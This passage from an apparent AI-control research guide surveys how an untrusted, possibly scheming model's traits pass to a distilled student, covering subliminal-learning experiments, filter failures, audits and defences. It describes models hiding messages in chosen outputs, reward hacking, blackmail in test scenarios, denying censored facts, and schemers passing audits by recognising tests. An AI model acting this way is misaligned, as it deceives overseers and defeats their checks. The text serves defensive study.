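The model may still have some choice over the object itself. If many compounds would pass the staff's test, the model can send a message through which one it picks. Asking for the cheapest compound that passes removes that choice, provided the staff can confirm that it is the cheapest. A long formal proof can hide a much longer message, so only the verdict on whether the proof is valid should leave the isolated machine.

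Discarding explanations works best when a machine can check the result. Reviewers judging a research plan need the reasons for it, and those reasons may be the most valuable thing the model produced. A trusted model could write a new explanation from the bare result, but it may not understand the result well enough. Roger and Greenblatt tried this with mathematics problems by giving GPT-3.5 the final answers from GPT-4 and having it write new solutions. These solutions scored lower than those GPT-3.5 produced by rewriting GPT-4's own solutions.

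When the untrusted model must have some freedom in how it answers, the laboratory can still control who reads the text. A message to another model has no effect if no model ever sees it, so staff can keep the untrusted model's writing out of other models' prompts and training data, and delete it once people have finished with it. The major drawback is that the laboratory then can't train a trusted student model on that writing. A laboratory that wants such a student can standardise and rewrite the text first, but this protects only against deliberate messages, and a teacher model's traits can also pass to a student without one.

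## What a student inherits besides knowledge

When a laboratory fine-tunes a small trusted model on an untrusted model's answers about biology, the small model may also pick up traits that have nothing to do with biology. This can happen even if staff have checked and rewritten every answer and found no hidden message, because a trait can slightly change everything a model writes, and training on enough of that writing can reproduce the trait.

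### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated this with lists of numbers.

1. They took a model, GPT-4.1 nano, and gave one copy a *system prompt* (standing instructions that come before every conversation) telling it to love owls. This copy was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384.
3. They discarded every reply that wasn't a plain list of numbers in a strict format.
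4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. This was the student.
5. They asked the student in many different ways what its favourite animal was.

The original model chose the owl about 12% of the time, and the student chose it more than 60% of the time. The same method worked for other animals and for trees. As a control, the team trained another student on numbers from the original model without the instruction. That student did not develop the preference, so training on numbers alone doesn't produce it.

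Misalignment passed to students in the same way, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) later found in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* that about 30% of a student's answers were misaligned after it trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the same group reports that a teacher instructed to be evil raised its student's rate of unsafe answers to 33.7%, compared with 2.0% for a control. When asked for a wish, the control student gave answers such as ending hunger. The evil teacher's student, which had also trained only on numbers, answered that it would eliminate the laws restricting it.

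A laboratory wouldn't train its student on random numbers, so the more realistic tests matter more. Cloud and colleagues also had teachers write computer code and step-by-step reasoning for mathematics problems. They kept only the reasoning that reached the correct answer and passed an alignment filter. Students of the misaligned teacher still became misaligned, unlike students of the aligned teachers.

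### No message and no reader

Subliminal learning, unlike a hidden message, can occur without the teacher intending it or detecting anything unusual in its numbers. The teacher's preference for owls changes some of the digits it generates.

The data also contains no message for a reader to decode. Cloud and colleagues put examples of the data in a model's prompt and asked it to identify the trait, but it couldn't do so reliably. The student acquires the trait only when training on the data changes its weights. A test that compares how much two models gain from reading a text, such as the steganographic gap, would therefore probably detect nothing.

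### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues prove that this kind of transfer is expected between networks that start from the same weights. If the student takes a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, it can't move away from the teacher on the trait.

The argument is short when training penalises squared differences. Call the shared starting weights $\theta_0$, and let $L$ be a loss that falls as the trait becomes stronger. The teacher takes one small training step on $L$, which changes its weights by $\Delta_T = -\varepsilon \nabla L(\theta_0)$. The student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on some unrelated inputs. Let $J$ be a table showing how much each output on those inputs changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta_T$, so the student's step is $\Delta_S = \alpha J^\top J \Delta_T$,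 where $\alpha$ sets its size. Then

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \alpha \, \|J \Delta_T\|^2 \;\geq\; 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. That direction was the one that lowered $L$, so to first order the student's step can't raise $L$:

$$\nabla L(\theta_0) \cdot \Delta_S = -\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \;\leq\; 0$$

Nothing in the argument depends on what the inputs are about.

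A model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why the shared start matters. Both weights begin at 0, and $b$ is the strength of the trait. Training the teacher raises its $b$ to 1. On an unrelated task, the model's output is $a + b$, so the teacher now outputs 1 where the original model output 0. The student learns to imitate this output by raising $a$ and $b$ equally, since both contribute equally to it. It matches the teacher's output at $a = b = 0.5$, so it has acquired half the trait by training only on the unrelated task. A student with a different design, whose output on the same task is $a - b$, would reach 1 by raising $a$ to 0.5 and lowering $b$ to −0.5, which would leave it further from the trait than when it began.

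The same thing happens in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and a few more with no assigned meaning, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls ghost outputs. When the teacher learns to recognise digits, its ghost outputs change too, because they depend on the same inner layers. A student with the same starting weights then learns to imitate only the teacher's ghost outputs, on images of random noise. After this training, the student can classify digits, although it saw no images of digits and none of the teacher's digit outputs.

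The theorem leaves out several features of the experiments with language models:

- It covers a single small step by each model, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) extends the explanation to longer training in the digit experiment.
- It assumes that the student sees the teacher's exact outputs, which for a language model are the probabilities of every possible next token. A student that trains on text sees only the tokens the teacher happened to pick.
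- It assumes that nobody has filtered the data.
- It gives no minimum for the transfer. If the unrelated outputs don't depend on the weights that changed, $J\Delta_T$ is zero and the student learns nothing.
- Its teacher has different weights from the original model. The owl teacher had the same weights and only a different instruction.

The theorem partly explains the owl result, but nobody could have used it to predict that the rate would rise from 12% to 60%.

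### One direction in the activations

Researchers first tried to find which parts of the data carried the signal. As Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes a number such as 087 more likely. Schrodi and colleagues then found that the trait still passed to the student when they trained only on tokens without such links. They located the signal at a few positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. This identifies which tokens matter but doesn't explain how they give the student a preference.

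Blank and colleagues propose an answer. While a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Adding a fixed list of numbers to them, a *steering vector*, can change the model's behaviour, for example by making it talk about cats. In their account, an instruction to love cats has much the same effect as a steering vector, and the student learns to add a similar vector by itself. They calculate the two vectors as average differences in activations:

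$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{(with the cat instruction)} - \text{(with a neutral instruction)}$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \text{(student after training)} - \text{(original model)}$$

This would explain how meaningless data can transmit a trait. The vector makes the model favour cats in conversation and also changes which numbers it generates. Filtering out every mention of cats leaves these numbers in the data. The student learns the vector because it helps predict the numbers, so it also acquires the preference for cats.

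Their evidence comes mostly from interventions. Adding the student's vector to the original model produced the preference without any training, and reversing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the preference. When the team cancelled the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. When they used the vector instead of an instruction, the trait still passed to the student. Preferences transferred better for animals whose vectors steered the model better, with a correlation of 0.75 across 16 animals. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model, and students didn't learn those preferences.

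Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, reached a different result for teachers given an instruction. They compared students of a teacher instructed to love an animal with students of a teacher given a steering vector for that animal. Students of the steered teacher learned its vector at the same layer where it was applied. Students of the instructed teacher preferred the animal at least as strongly, but their activations showed no such match. Training only a steering vector on the instructed teacher's numbers also failed to transfer the preference reliably.

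Hadley and Gultepe argue that the preference affects the numbers through accidental connections in the model's weights. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. The effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if the connection between cats and numbers were meaningful. They tried only one version of this test and usually eight animals, so they don't claim that noise is the whole explanation.

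The two accounts may conflict less than they seem. Hadley and Gultepe took their cat vector from the request "Tell me about cat", while Blank and colleagues took theirs from the instruction to love cats, and a model could represent a topic and a liking for it differently. The teams also used mostly different models. But the failure to train a single vector on the instructed teacher's data is still a difficulty for the single-direction account, and Blank and colleagues say their own vector doesn't explain the whole effect. Both teams agree that the numbers reflect peculiarities of a particular model.

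### How small biases add up

Liu and colleagues explain how a signal too weak to notice in any one example can change a student. They define the *preference gap* of a reply $r$ as

$$G(r) = \log P_{\text{biased}}(r) - \log P_{\text{neutral}}(r)$$

which compares how likely the model is to write $r$ with the biased instruction and with neutral ones. A single reply may have a positive or a negative gap. But averaged over replies that the biased teacher writes, $G$ can't be negative, and it is above zero whenever the instruction changes the teacher's choices at all.

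For example, suppose that a love of owls raises the chance of a 7 from 10% to 11%. Each 7 then has a gap of 0.0953 and each other digit has a gap of −0.0112, for an average of

$$0.11 \times 0.0953 - 0.89 \times 0.0112 \approx 0.0005$$

No single list of thirty digits looks unusual, but the small differences add up across lists. A set of ten thousand would be more than $e^{150}$ times as likely under the biased teacher as under the neutral one.

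Their measurements are consistent with this. A single example's gap hardly predicted its effect on the student, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. But when they sorted the examples into ten groups and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the group's average gap correlated with the student's drift towards the trait at between 0.77 and 0.85. The effect on behaviour was clear in a Qwen model and much weaker in a Llama model.

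### An artefact of cheap training?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning depends on training with *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and learning a small addition to them. The *rank* $r$ limits how complicated the addition can be. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning trains 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000.

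In their experiments, animal preferences transferred weakly at very low and high ranks and most strongly at intermediate ones. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the one for eagles at rank 64, while the one for dolphins never transferred. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning, in three models. They found that transfer depended on the *optimizer*, the rule that turns training errors into weight changes. It occurred with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but not with plain gradient descent.

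The student's system prompt also mattered. Nief and colleagues trained one student to like wolves under a system prompt that identified it as Qwen. When tested with the same prompt, it chose the wolf up to 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. With an empty prompt, the figure was 12.9%. Switching off the learned addition at just the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. An auditor who tests a student with a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss a strong trait.

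A laboratory shouldn't assume that full fine-tuning is safe. The cases where transfer failed all involve simple preferences. Blank and colleagues found that a steering vector can still pass to a student under full fine-tuning, though less strongly and less consistently. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its method.

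### How much passes, and which traits

More data makes the transfer stronger and more specific. Dong and colleagues gave teachers preferences for 16 animals and trained students on 1,000 to 40,000 of the teachers' number lists. With 1,000 lists, the intended animal stood out in only 2 of the 16 cases, so a student whose teacher liked tigers might come to prefer lions. With 40,000 lists, the right animal stood out in 14 cases. The rate of unsafe answers from the evil teacher's student also rose, from 10.7% with 10,000 examples to 23.0% with 20,000 and 33.7% with 40,000.

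Repeating examples strengthened the trait less than adding new ones. When the team fixed the length of training at 60,000 examples and varied how many were distinct, the trait grew stronger as the number of distinct examples increased. A laboratory that first tests its data on a small scale might therefore see no problem, then produce one in the full training run.

The kind of question used in training also makes a large difference. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) started with Llama teachers that gave misaligned answers 83% of the time, and trained students on either open-ended requests or mathematics problems. Before training, the student gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. The table shows the rate after training.

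| How the student learned | Open-ended requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities on that text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Writing its own text, which the teacher scores | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The mathematics set was more than six times as large as the set of open-ended requests but transferred much less. A likely reason is that the teacher has far more choices when giving advice than when doing a calculation. Traces of bad advice also slip past a filter more easily, so some of the transfer from open-ended requests may have come from content that a stricter filter would have caught.

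Askin and colleagues then varied separately which misaligned model wrote the answers and which one, the teacher, supplied the probabilities that the student learned to match. When the teacher was misaligned in medical tutoring, the student's medical tutoring was misaligned 65.2% of the time after training on that model's answers and 61.5% after training on answers from a model misaligned in summarising sports. With the sports model as the teacher, the figures were 5.0% and 8.5%. The teacher therefore determined where the misalignment appeared, and the data determined how much of it the student acquired. An aligned teacher could also restore a misaligned student, even on data written to cause misalignment.

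Some traits pass more easily than others. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teachers on questions from standard tests and then trained students on unrelated material. The teachers' improvement in test scores carried over to the students under all four training methods it tried. A *backdoor*, in this case a hidden rule about when to refuse, passed only weakly through text and much more strongly when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. Dong and colleagues found that a teacher trained on mathematics made its students better at mathematics through number lists alone. A student can thus inherit useful ability in the same way as a bad trait. It can also inherit familiarity with a test, which makes its score on that test misleading.

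None of these experiments tests whether a student inherits a disposition to deceive strategically, the trait that worries the laboratory most. Nature Asia, summarising the work by Cloud and colleagues, notes that traits such as favourite animals are simplistic and that it isn't clear how more complex ones would pass to a student. The single-direction account gives some reason for hope, because a trait that no steering vector can produce shouldn't transfer. A plan that depends on recognising when nobody is watching may be such a trait. But general ill will evidently does transfer, as the evil teacher's student shows, and a student that has it might work out such a plan for itself.

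### Transfer between model families

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, another company's model. Transfer between different GPT models also failed, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because those two came from the same earlier checkpoint. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026, states the condition for transfer a little more loosely, requiring base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

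Blank and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in how models represent concepts. If steering towards an animal shifts a Qwen model's numbers differently from an OLMo model's, OLMo can't learn the preference from Qwen's numbers. As their explanation implies, they found that applying OLMo's own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Liu and colleagues also measured much weaker transfer between models than within one.

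Other results don't fit a strict rule, because some traits have crossed from one model family to another and survived filtering. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was another model, removed every mention of that model's name from its output, and trained a Gemma student on the result. When the teacher was told it was GPT, the student ranked GPT as its own most likely identity after 100,000 examples. The comparison students trained on data from an ordinary Qwen teacher, so the effect wasn't just a result of learning from Qwen. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits crossed between models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

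The studies probably disagree because they examined two different effects under one name. Number lists mostly carry patterns that only a closely related model can pick up. Text on many subjects also carries the teacher's choices of emphasis, example and tone, which any model can pick up in much the same way. A filter can miss each of these choices individually. This doesn't explain why Dong and colleagues also saw weak transfer of animal and plant preferences between model families from restricted data. That effect grew with the number of examples, so a small experiment could easily have missed it.

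The risk is greatest when the student and teacher come from the same pretrained model, which is also the most convenient arrangement for a laboratory. A company's trusted and untrusted models may well share this origin, especially if the student is to be about as large as its teacher. Long reinforcement learning will have moved the teacher's weights away from that common start, which may reduce the risk. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) found in small digit-recognising networks that students learned more as the teacher improved, but less once its weights had moved too far. It isn't clear how far a large language model's weights would have to move to have the same effect.

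### Why filtering the content fails

A content filter checks each example separately for any mention or implication of the trait. In the case of the extra 7s, it would find nothing, because a neutral model could have written any one of the lists. Cloud and colleagues tried using language models as classifiers and read many of the examples themselves, but neither method revealed the traits.

Looking inside the model doesn't help much either. Hadley and Gultepe fed the number lists to the original model and found no trace of the animal in its activations. The gradients, which show how training on the data would change the model, did point towards the animal when the teacher had a steering vector, but not when it had an instruction. Even then, the team recognised the signal only because they knew which animals to look for. The preference gap has the same limitation, because calculating it requires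 the biased instruction. A laboratory could use these methods to test for a trait it already suspects, but it doesn't know what hidden traits its untrusted model has.

Filtering can fail even when the teacher writes none of the text. In one method that Askin and colleagues tested, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies only the probability that it would have written each token. Another model discarded 15% to 20% of the answers as misaligned before the student trained on the rest. After three rounds of training, the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter. In another test, students trained on reference solutions to mathematics problems, together with the misaligned teacher's probabilities for every token. Their rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 21.8%.

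Filters are still worth using because they remove the harmful content they can detect. But a student trained on clean data may still inherit a harmful trait, and testing may not reveal that trait if it includes behaving well during tests. The laboratory therefore needs to record which model wrote each training example, which model supplied any probabilities, and any pretrained model that those models share with the student.

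## Training and auditing a trusted student

Most of the safeguards described so far apply to one answer at a time, so the laboratory has to keep applying them for as long as it uses the untrusted model. Training a student model could save much of that effort. If the student learns what the teacher knows about biology without picking up its harmful traits, the staff can talk to it freely and give it tools while the original stays isolated. But a student can inherit traits that nobody can see in its training data, so the laboratory has to control how it trains the student and then audit the result.

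### The procedure

1. **Choose the student.** It should be a model that the staff already trust. They should also know whether it comes from the same pretrained model as the teacher, because this affects both what it inherits and what an audit can find.
2. **Choose the prompts.** They should cover the skills the laboratory wants and little else. Where possible, they should leave the teacher little freedom in how it answers, as a calculation does.
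3. **Generate the answers.** The untrusted model writes them on isolated machines, and the staff record which model wrote each one.
4. **Filter them.** A program discards answers that it can show to be wrong and standardises the layout of the rest. A cheap AI model then screens everything, stronger trusted models examine what it flags, and people judge the hardest cases.
5. **Train the student.** The staff save copies, or *checkpoints*, at regular intervals. They also train a control student in the same way, on answers from a model they have no reason to suspect.
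6. **Audit it.** An *audit* is a systematic attempt to discover a model's hidden aims or behaviours. The staff put the same questions to the student, its checkpoints and the control.
7. **Decide.** They can use the student, discard it or try again with different data. They also have to decide what the result reveals about the teacher.

An audit can only sample a student's behaviour, so it may miss rare failures. The theorem in *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* covers these failures too, but only if the staff keep consulting the untrusted AI while they use the student.

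### Why a student might behave better than its teacher

In the 2025 essay on distillation for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argued that developers can't be very selective about the data they use to train a strong model, because they need whatever raises its abilities most, even if some of it also teaches bad behavior. Once the model exists, it can answer any questions they like at little expense, so they can choose questions that show its skills without showing the bad behavior.

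The essay's main example is *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. Suppose a model did a lot of this during reinforcement learning and became a schemer as a result. Its developers couldn't simply have thrown out the hacked attempts during that training, because there were too many, the model also learned useful things from them, and continued training would have taught it to get past the filter. Before distillation, however, they can fine-tune the model to stop cheating on one limited set of tasks, discard any attempts that still cheat, and train the student on the rest. The student is then never trained on the behaviour that made the teacher a schemer, even if the teacher is still one.

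Greenblatt also hopes, more speculatively, that a student might learn to predict what a schemer would write without becoming one. Many schemers could have written the same training answers while planning to betray their developers in different ways. A student that imitates a mixture of them would sometimes follow one of the less effective plans, and the staff might catch it. To encourage this kind of prediction, the staff could label the teacher's text as coming from a potentially misaligned AI and a weaker, trusted model's text as coming from an aligned one. A little reinforcement learning under the "aligned" label might then give the student the teacher's abilities without its aims. It might also make the student act like the schemer, since that is the most capable behaviour it can imitate.

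Distillation is appealing in large part because it takes little compute, which lets developers try many versions. Greenblatt is less sure that it saves as much compute on pretraining as on reinforcement learning, and doesn't know whether it could produce a base model as good as GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the original compute.

A student that learns the skills can still turn out misaligned. Some of the answers may be bad in ways too subtle for the filters to catch, either by accident or because the teacher poisoned them. Even if all the answers are harmless, they may contain enough information about the teacher for training to rebuild a similar model, and subliminal learning shows that something like this does happen. The worst possibility, which Greenblatt considers close to hopeless, is that training any model to this level of ability tends to produce a schemer, whatever the data.

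If subtle sabotage in the data is the only problem, questioning the student during training may expose it. The student starts out honest but too weak to understand the sabotage, and by the end it may understand and lie. In between, there may be a period when it understands and is still honest. The staff can ask each checkpoint what was wrong with the examples it has just trained on, and they can put the most suspect examples last to make such a period more likely. If a checkpoint points to a sabotaged passage, people can check the passage themselves instead of trusting the checkpoint.

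### Removing an ability before distilling

Sometimes the laboratory knows exactly what it doesn't want to pass on, such as knowledge of its own security measures. *Unlearning* means training a model to stop showing a particular ability. Unlearning alone usually only hides the ability, and a few steps of fine-tuning can bring it back.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether distillation makes the removal of an ability last. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove its Korean by training it to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean text. The two models then behaved almost identically, but the one originally trained on Korean picked the language up again much faster than the other learned it. A new student with random starting weights, trained on the same outputs, learned Korean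 about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. The ability had survived in the original model's weights, and training on the outputs did not pass it to the new student.

Students of teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning were also much harder to retrain than those teachers. How much harder depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In a similar experiment that tried to remove multiplication and division, the teacher still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems after the least successful method, compared with 1.3% after the best. The student of that less successful teacher was still much harder to retrain than the teacher, but easier to retrain than the students from the other methods.

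Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{teacher}}$ is the teacher's weights after unlearning, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher when $\alpha = 0$, and from random weights when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. More damage takes more computing to repair but makes the removal more durable. At the method's strongest setting, the removal was as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computing. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

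The laboratory can do this for an ability it can name and supply examples of, but not for an aim it hasn't identified. The experiment is still a reason to choose the student carefully. If the laboratory starts from a copy of the untrusted model and trains it to behave well, anything hidden in the original weights may still be there.

### The double bind

Prasanna and colleagues argue that distilling a misaligned model should help its developers whether or not the student inherits the misalignment. They call this the *Distillation Double Bind*. The argument runs as follows:

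1. The teacher is misaligned and capable enough to pass an audit anyway.
2. To do that, a model needs particular abilities, such as recognising when it is being tested and telling a trap from a real opportunity. Below some level of ability, no misaligned model can pass.
3. The student is still below that level after distillation.
4. The teacher's misalignment either passes to the student or doesn't.
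5. If it does, an audit of the student finds it, and the developers have indirect evidence against the teacher.
6. If it doesn't, the developers have a trusted model with some of the teacher's skills.

If the third premise is false, the student inherits both the teacher's misalignment and enough ability to hide it. It then passes its audit, and the staff give it work they would never have given the teacher. Such a student would be especially dangerous as a monitor of other models.

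A clean audit looks the same whether the student is harmless or has escaped detection in this way. The staff therefore need separate evidence that the student couldn't have deceived them, such as a poor score on the kind of quiz that Shlegeris proposed for identifying trusted models. This requirement limits how much knowledge they can extract, because a student that learns to plan research, anticipate objections and work out how somebody designed an experiment is also learning much of what it would need to recognise an audit. The argument that the student couldn't have deceived them is strongest when it learns only narrow skills, and weakens as its abilities approach its teacher's.

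The argument also depends on distillation passing on some useful skill. A student that learned nothing would pass an audit too, but testing its skills would quickly reveal this.

Prasanna and colleagues test separately whether a student can acquire skills without acquiring a trait and whether it can reveal a secret that its teacher keeps. They don't test the double bind itself, because that would require a model that reliably passes audits by reasoning strategically about them, and nobody has built one for research.

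### Passing on a skill without a trait

In the test of skills, the teacher was Qwen3-30B, which is good at mathematics, and the trusted student was Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger but worse at it. A system prompt gave the teacher a preference for owls, wolves or elephants, as a stand-in for misalignment. About 60% of the training data was answers to everyday chat requests, and the other 40% was solutions to olympiad problems. The chat answers were included mainly to transmit the preference, because the solutions alone passed on little of it. The team removed every answer that contained the animal's name or any of 20 related words, or that a Claude model flagged.

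Training on 16,000 of these examples raised the student's accuracy in mathematics from 40% to 77%. About 15% of that improvement came from learning to put the answer in the required format. The share of replies naming the teacher's favourite animal rose from 1% to 34%, despite the filter. The team then tried several changes to the training.

| Change | Preference for the animal | Accuracy in mathematics |
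|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 examples repeated 16 times, instead of 16,000 examples once | 2% | About the same |
| Rewriting the questions but not the answers | 22% | 78% |
| Rewriting the answers a few paragraphs at a time | 11% | 73% |
| Rewriting whole answers | 5% | 53% |
| Replacing 5% to 20% of the data with the student's own answers | Lower | Lower |
| Naming the exact preference in the training prompt | Much lower | About the same |

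The student rewrote the solutions itself and often shortened long ones, which removed some of the reasoning it was supposed to learn. If a laboratory rewrites answers to destroy hidden messages, its student could fail to learn some skills for the same reason.

Naming the preference is a form of *inoculation prompting*. During training, a system prompt tells the student to love owls, so the prompt can account for the owl-loving pattern in the data without the student learning it as a habit. Staff remove the prompt before using the student. This worked better the more precisely the prompt described the preference, and a general instruction to love animals was not enough. A laboratory that could describe its teacher's misalignment this precisely would already know most of what an audit is meant to find.

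Repeating a small set of examples needs no such knowledge. It probably works because the student memorises the wording of those examples instead of learning the faint pattern that runs through thousands of different ones. This fits Dong and colleagues' earlier finding that new number lists strengthened a trait more than repeated ones did. Prasanna and colleagues don't know whether the method would also work for a complex trait like misalignment. The method also suits some kinds of knowledge better than others. A thousand solutions may be enough to teach a style of reasoning, but they can't contain most of a strong model's knowledge of biology.

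### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

An owl preference from a system prompt is artificial. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines traits that Gemini models picked up in ordinary training, including a tendency to doubt that the year is 2026 and a willingness to commit blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts. The model learned both to doubt the date and to blackmail from answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not from answers by other companies' models. The doubts about the date depended mainly on 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and the blackmail on 540 where an answer involved role-play. Replacing the answers to those prompts with another model's removed the corresponding trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect on either trait.

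In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) repeated much of this with publicly available models from different companies. Training a Nemotron student on answers from a Gemma teacher that committed blackmail nearly every time raised the student's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, while having a Qwen model answer them instead reduced it to 8.7%. However, a Qwen base model trained on the same teacher's answers hardly ever committed blackmail.

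Conmy also tested a Qwen teacher that often denied documented facts about subjects the Chinese government censors. A filter found four relevant examples among 20,000 and removed them, yet the Llama student denied about 35% of the facts after training, up from about 1% before. Adding 660 questions on these subjects with answers from a more honest model lowered the rate to about 5%.

Deletion probably fails because it leaves the student without examples of how to behave in those situations, so the student extrapolates from the teacher's remaining answers, which reflect the same general character. Another model's answers give the student different behavior to imitate.

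Both projects needed to know the trait to choose which answers to replace, and even then the link between blackmail and role-play wasn't obvious. But the laboratory could apply the idea more broadly by using the untrusted model's answers only for technical questions that its trusted models can't handle, and having a trusted model answer everything about advice, role-play and conduct. When Prasanna and colleagues mixed in the student's own answers, the student lost some skill because those answers also replaced some of the teacher's mathematics answers. Dividing the work by subject should avoid much of that loss, though nobody has shown that it would stop a disposition to deceive from passing through the technical answers.

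### Limiting how the student changes

Developers can also leave the data alone and restrict what training does to the student. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda(t)\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}})$$

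The second term measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have drifted from the original model's. The weight $\lambda(t)$ stays at its maximum for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. The team calls this *liminal training*.

Ordinary training on mathematics data from teachers that loved a particular animal raised the probability that students would name that animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points across five small models. Liminal training cut this increase to 0.85 points. The average gain in mathematics barely changed, from 23.0 points to 22.2, though one Llama model lost about 7 points of its gain. In another test, where the teacher solved its problems in French, ordinary training led the student to answer English questions in French about 75% of the time. Liminal training kept this rate at its original 5.5%, but accuracy reached only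 52%, compared with 59% after ordinary training.

The penalty was much less effective when applied only in the last pass, which left 39% of the answers in French and lowered accuracy to 42%. Stopping training early didn't prevent animal preferences from transferring. The team also tried to study misalignment but couldn't get it to transfer reliably to these models, so it is unknown whether the defence would work against it.

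Liu and colleagues propose limiting drift more narrowly, along one direction associated with the trait. Their method requires calibrating that direction beforehand, which is difficult for a laboratory that doesn't know which trait to look for.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, try to find the direction without knowing the trait. They reason that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes in much the same way, while different tasks need different skills. They have one teacher write datasets for several tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each, and record how the weights change. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ describes how the changes vary between datasets, their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

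$$S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

For example, suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 5 and 8 along that of a useful skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so it points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each average by the variance of the three changes gives $1/0.02 = 50$ for the trait and $5/6 \approx 0.83$ for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

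The staff can then remove or exaggerate that part of the student's training to find out what it does. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing it eliminated the animal preferences with little effect on the tasks. Strongly exaggerating it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, which someone could have noticed without knowing what to look for.

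The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no harmful trait, so people have to interpret the result. The direction could represent a writing style that all the datasets share. The method also needs the trait to be about equally strong in every dataset. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that passes unevenly is less worrying because the student won't acquire it reliably, but this does little to reassure a laboratory that fears a model that misbehaves only rarely. They tested only animal preferences and leave backdoors for future work.

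### Auditing the teacher through its student

If a student does inherit a trait, it may be more likely than its teacher to admit it. Prasanna and colleagues tested this on 14 model organisms from AuditBench, a collection of models for testing audits. All were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, and each had its own hidden quirk that it had been trained to deny. One subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another withheld information from people who might harm animals.

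Each teacher answered ordinary chat requests. The team then trained a student, starting from the original Llama-3.3-70B, on those answers and the teacher's probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. They asked teachers and students 50 questions, such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?", under three system prompts and counted how often the models described the quirk.

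| System prompt during the questions | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the model only a name and a maker | 4% | 16% |
| Also tells it that it has a secret goal and should be open about it | 7% | 40% |
| Orders it to state its goal and never deny having one | 22% | 65% |

The students' figures are the highest of 35 checkpoints, which gives the students an advantage. Simulating the same advantage for the teachers raised their rates only to about 6%, 10% and 26%.

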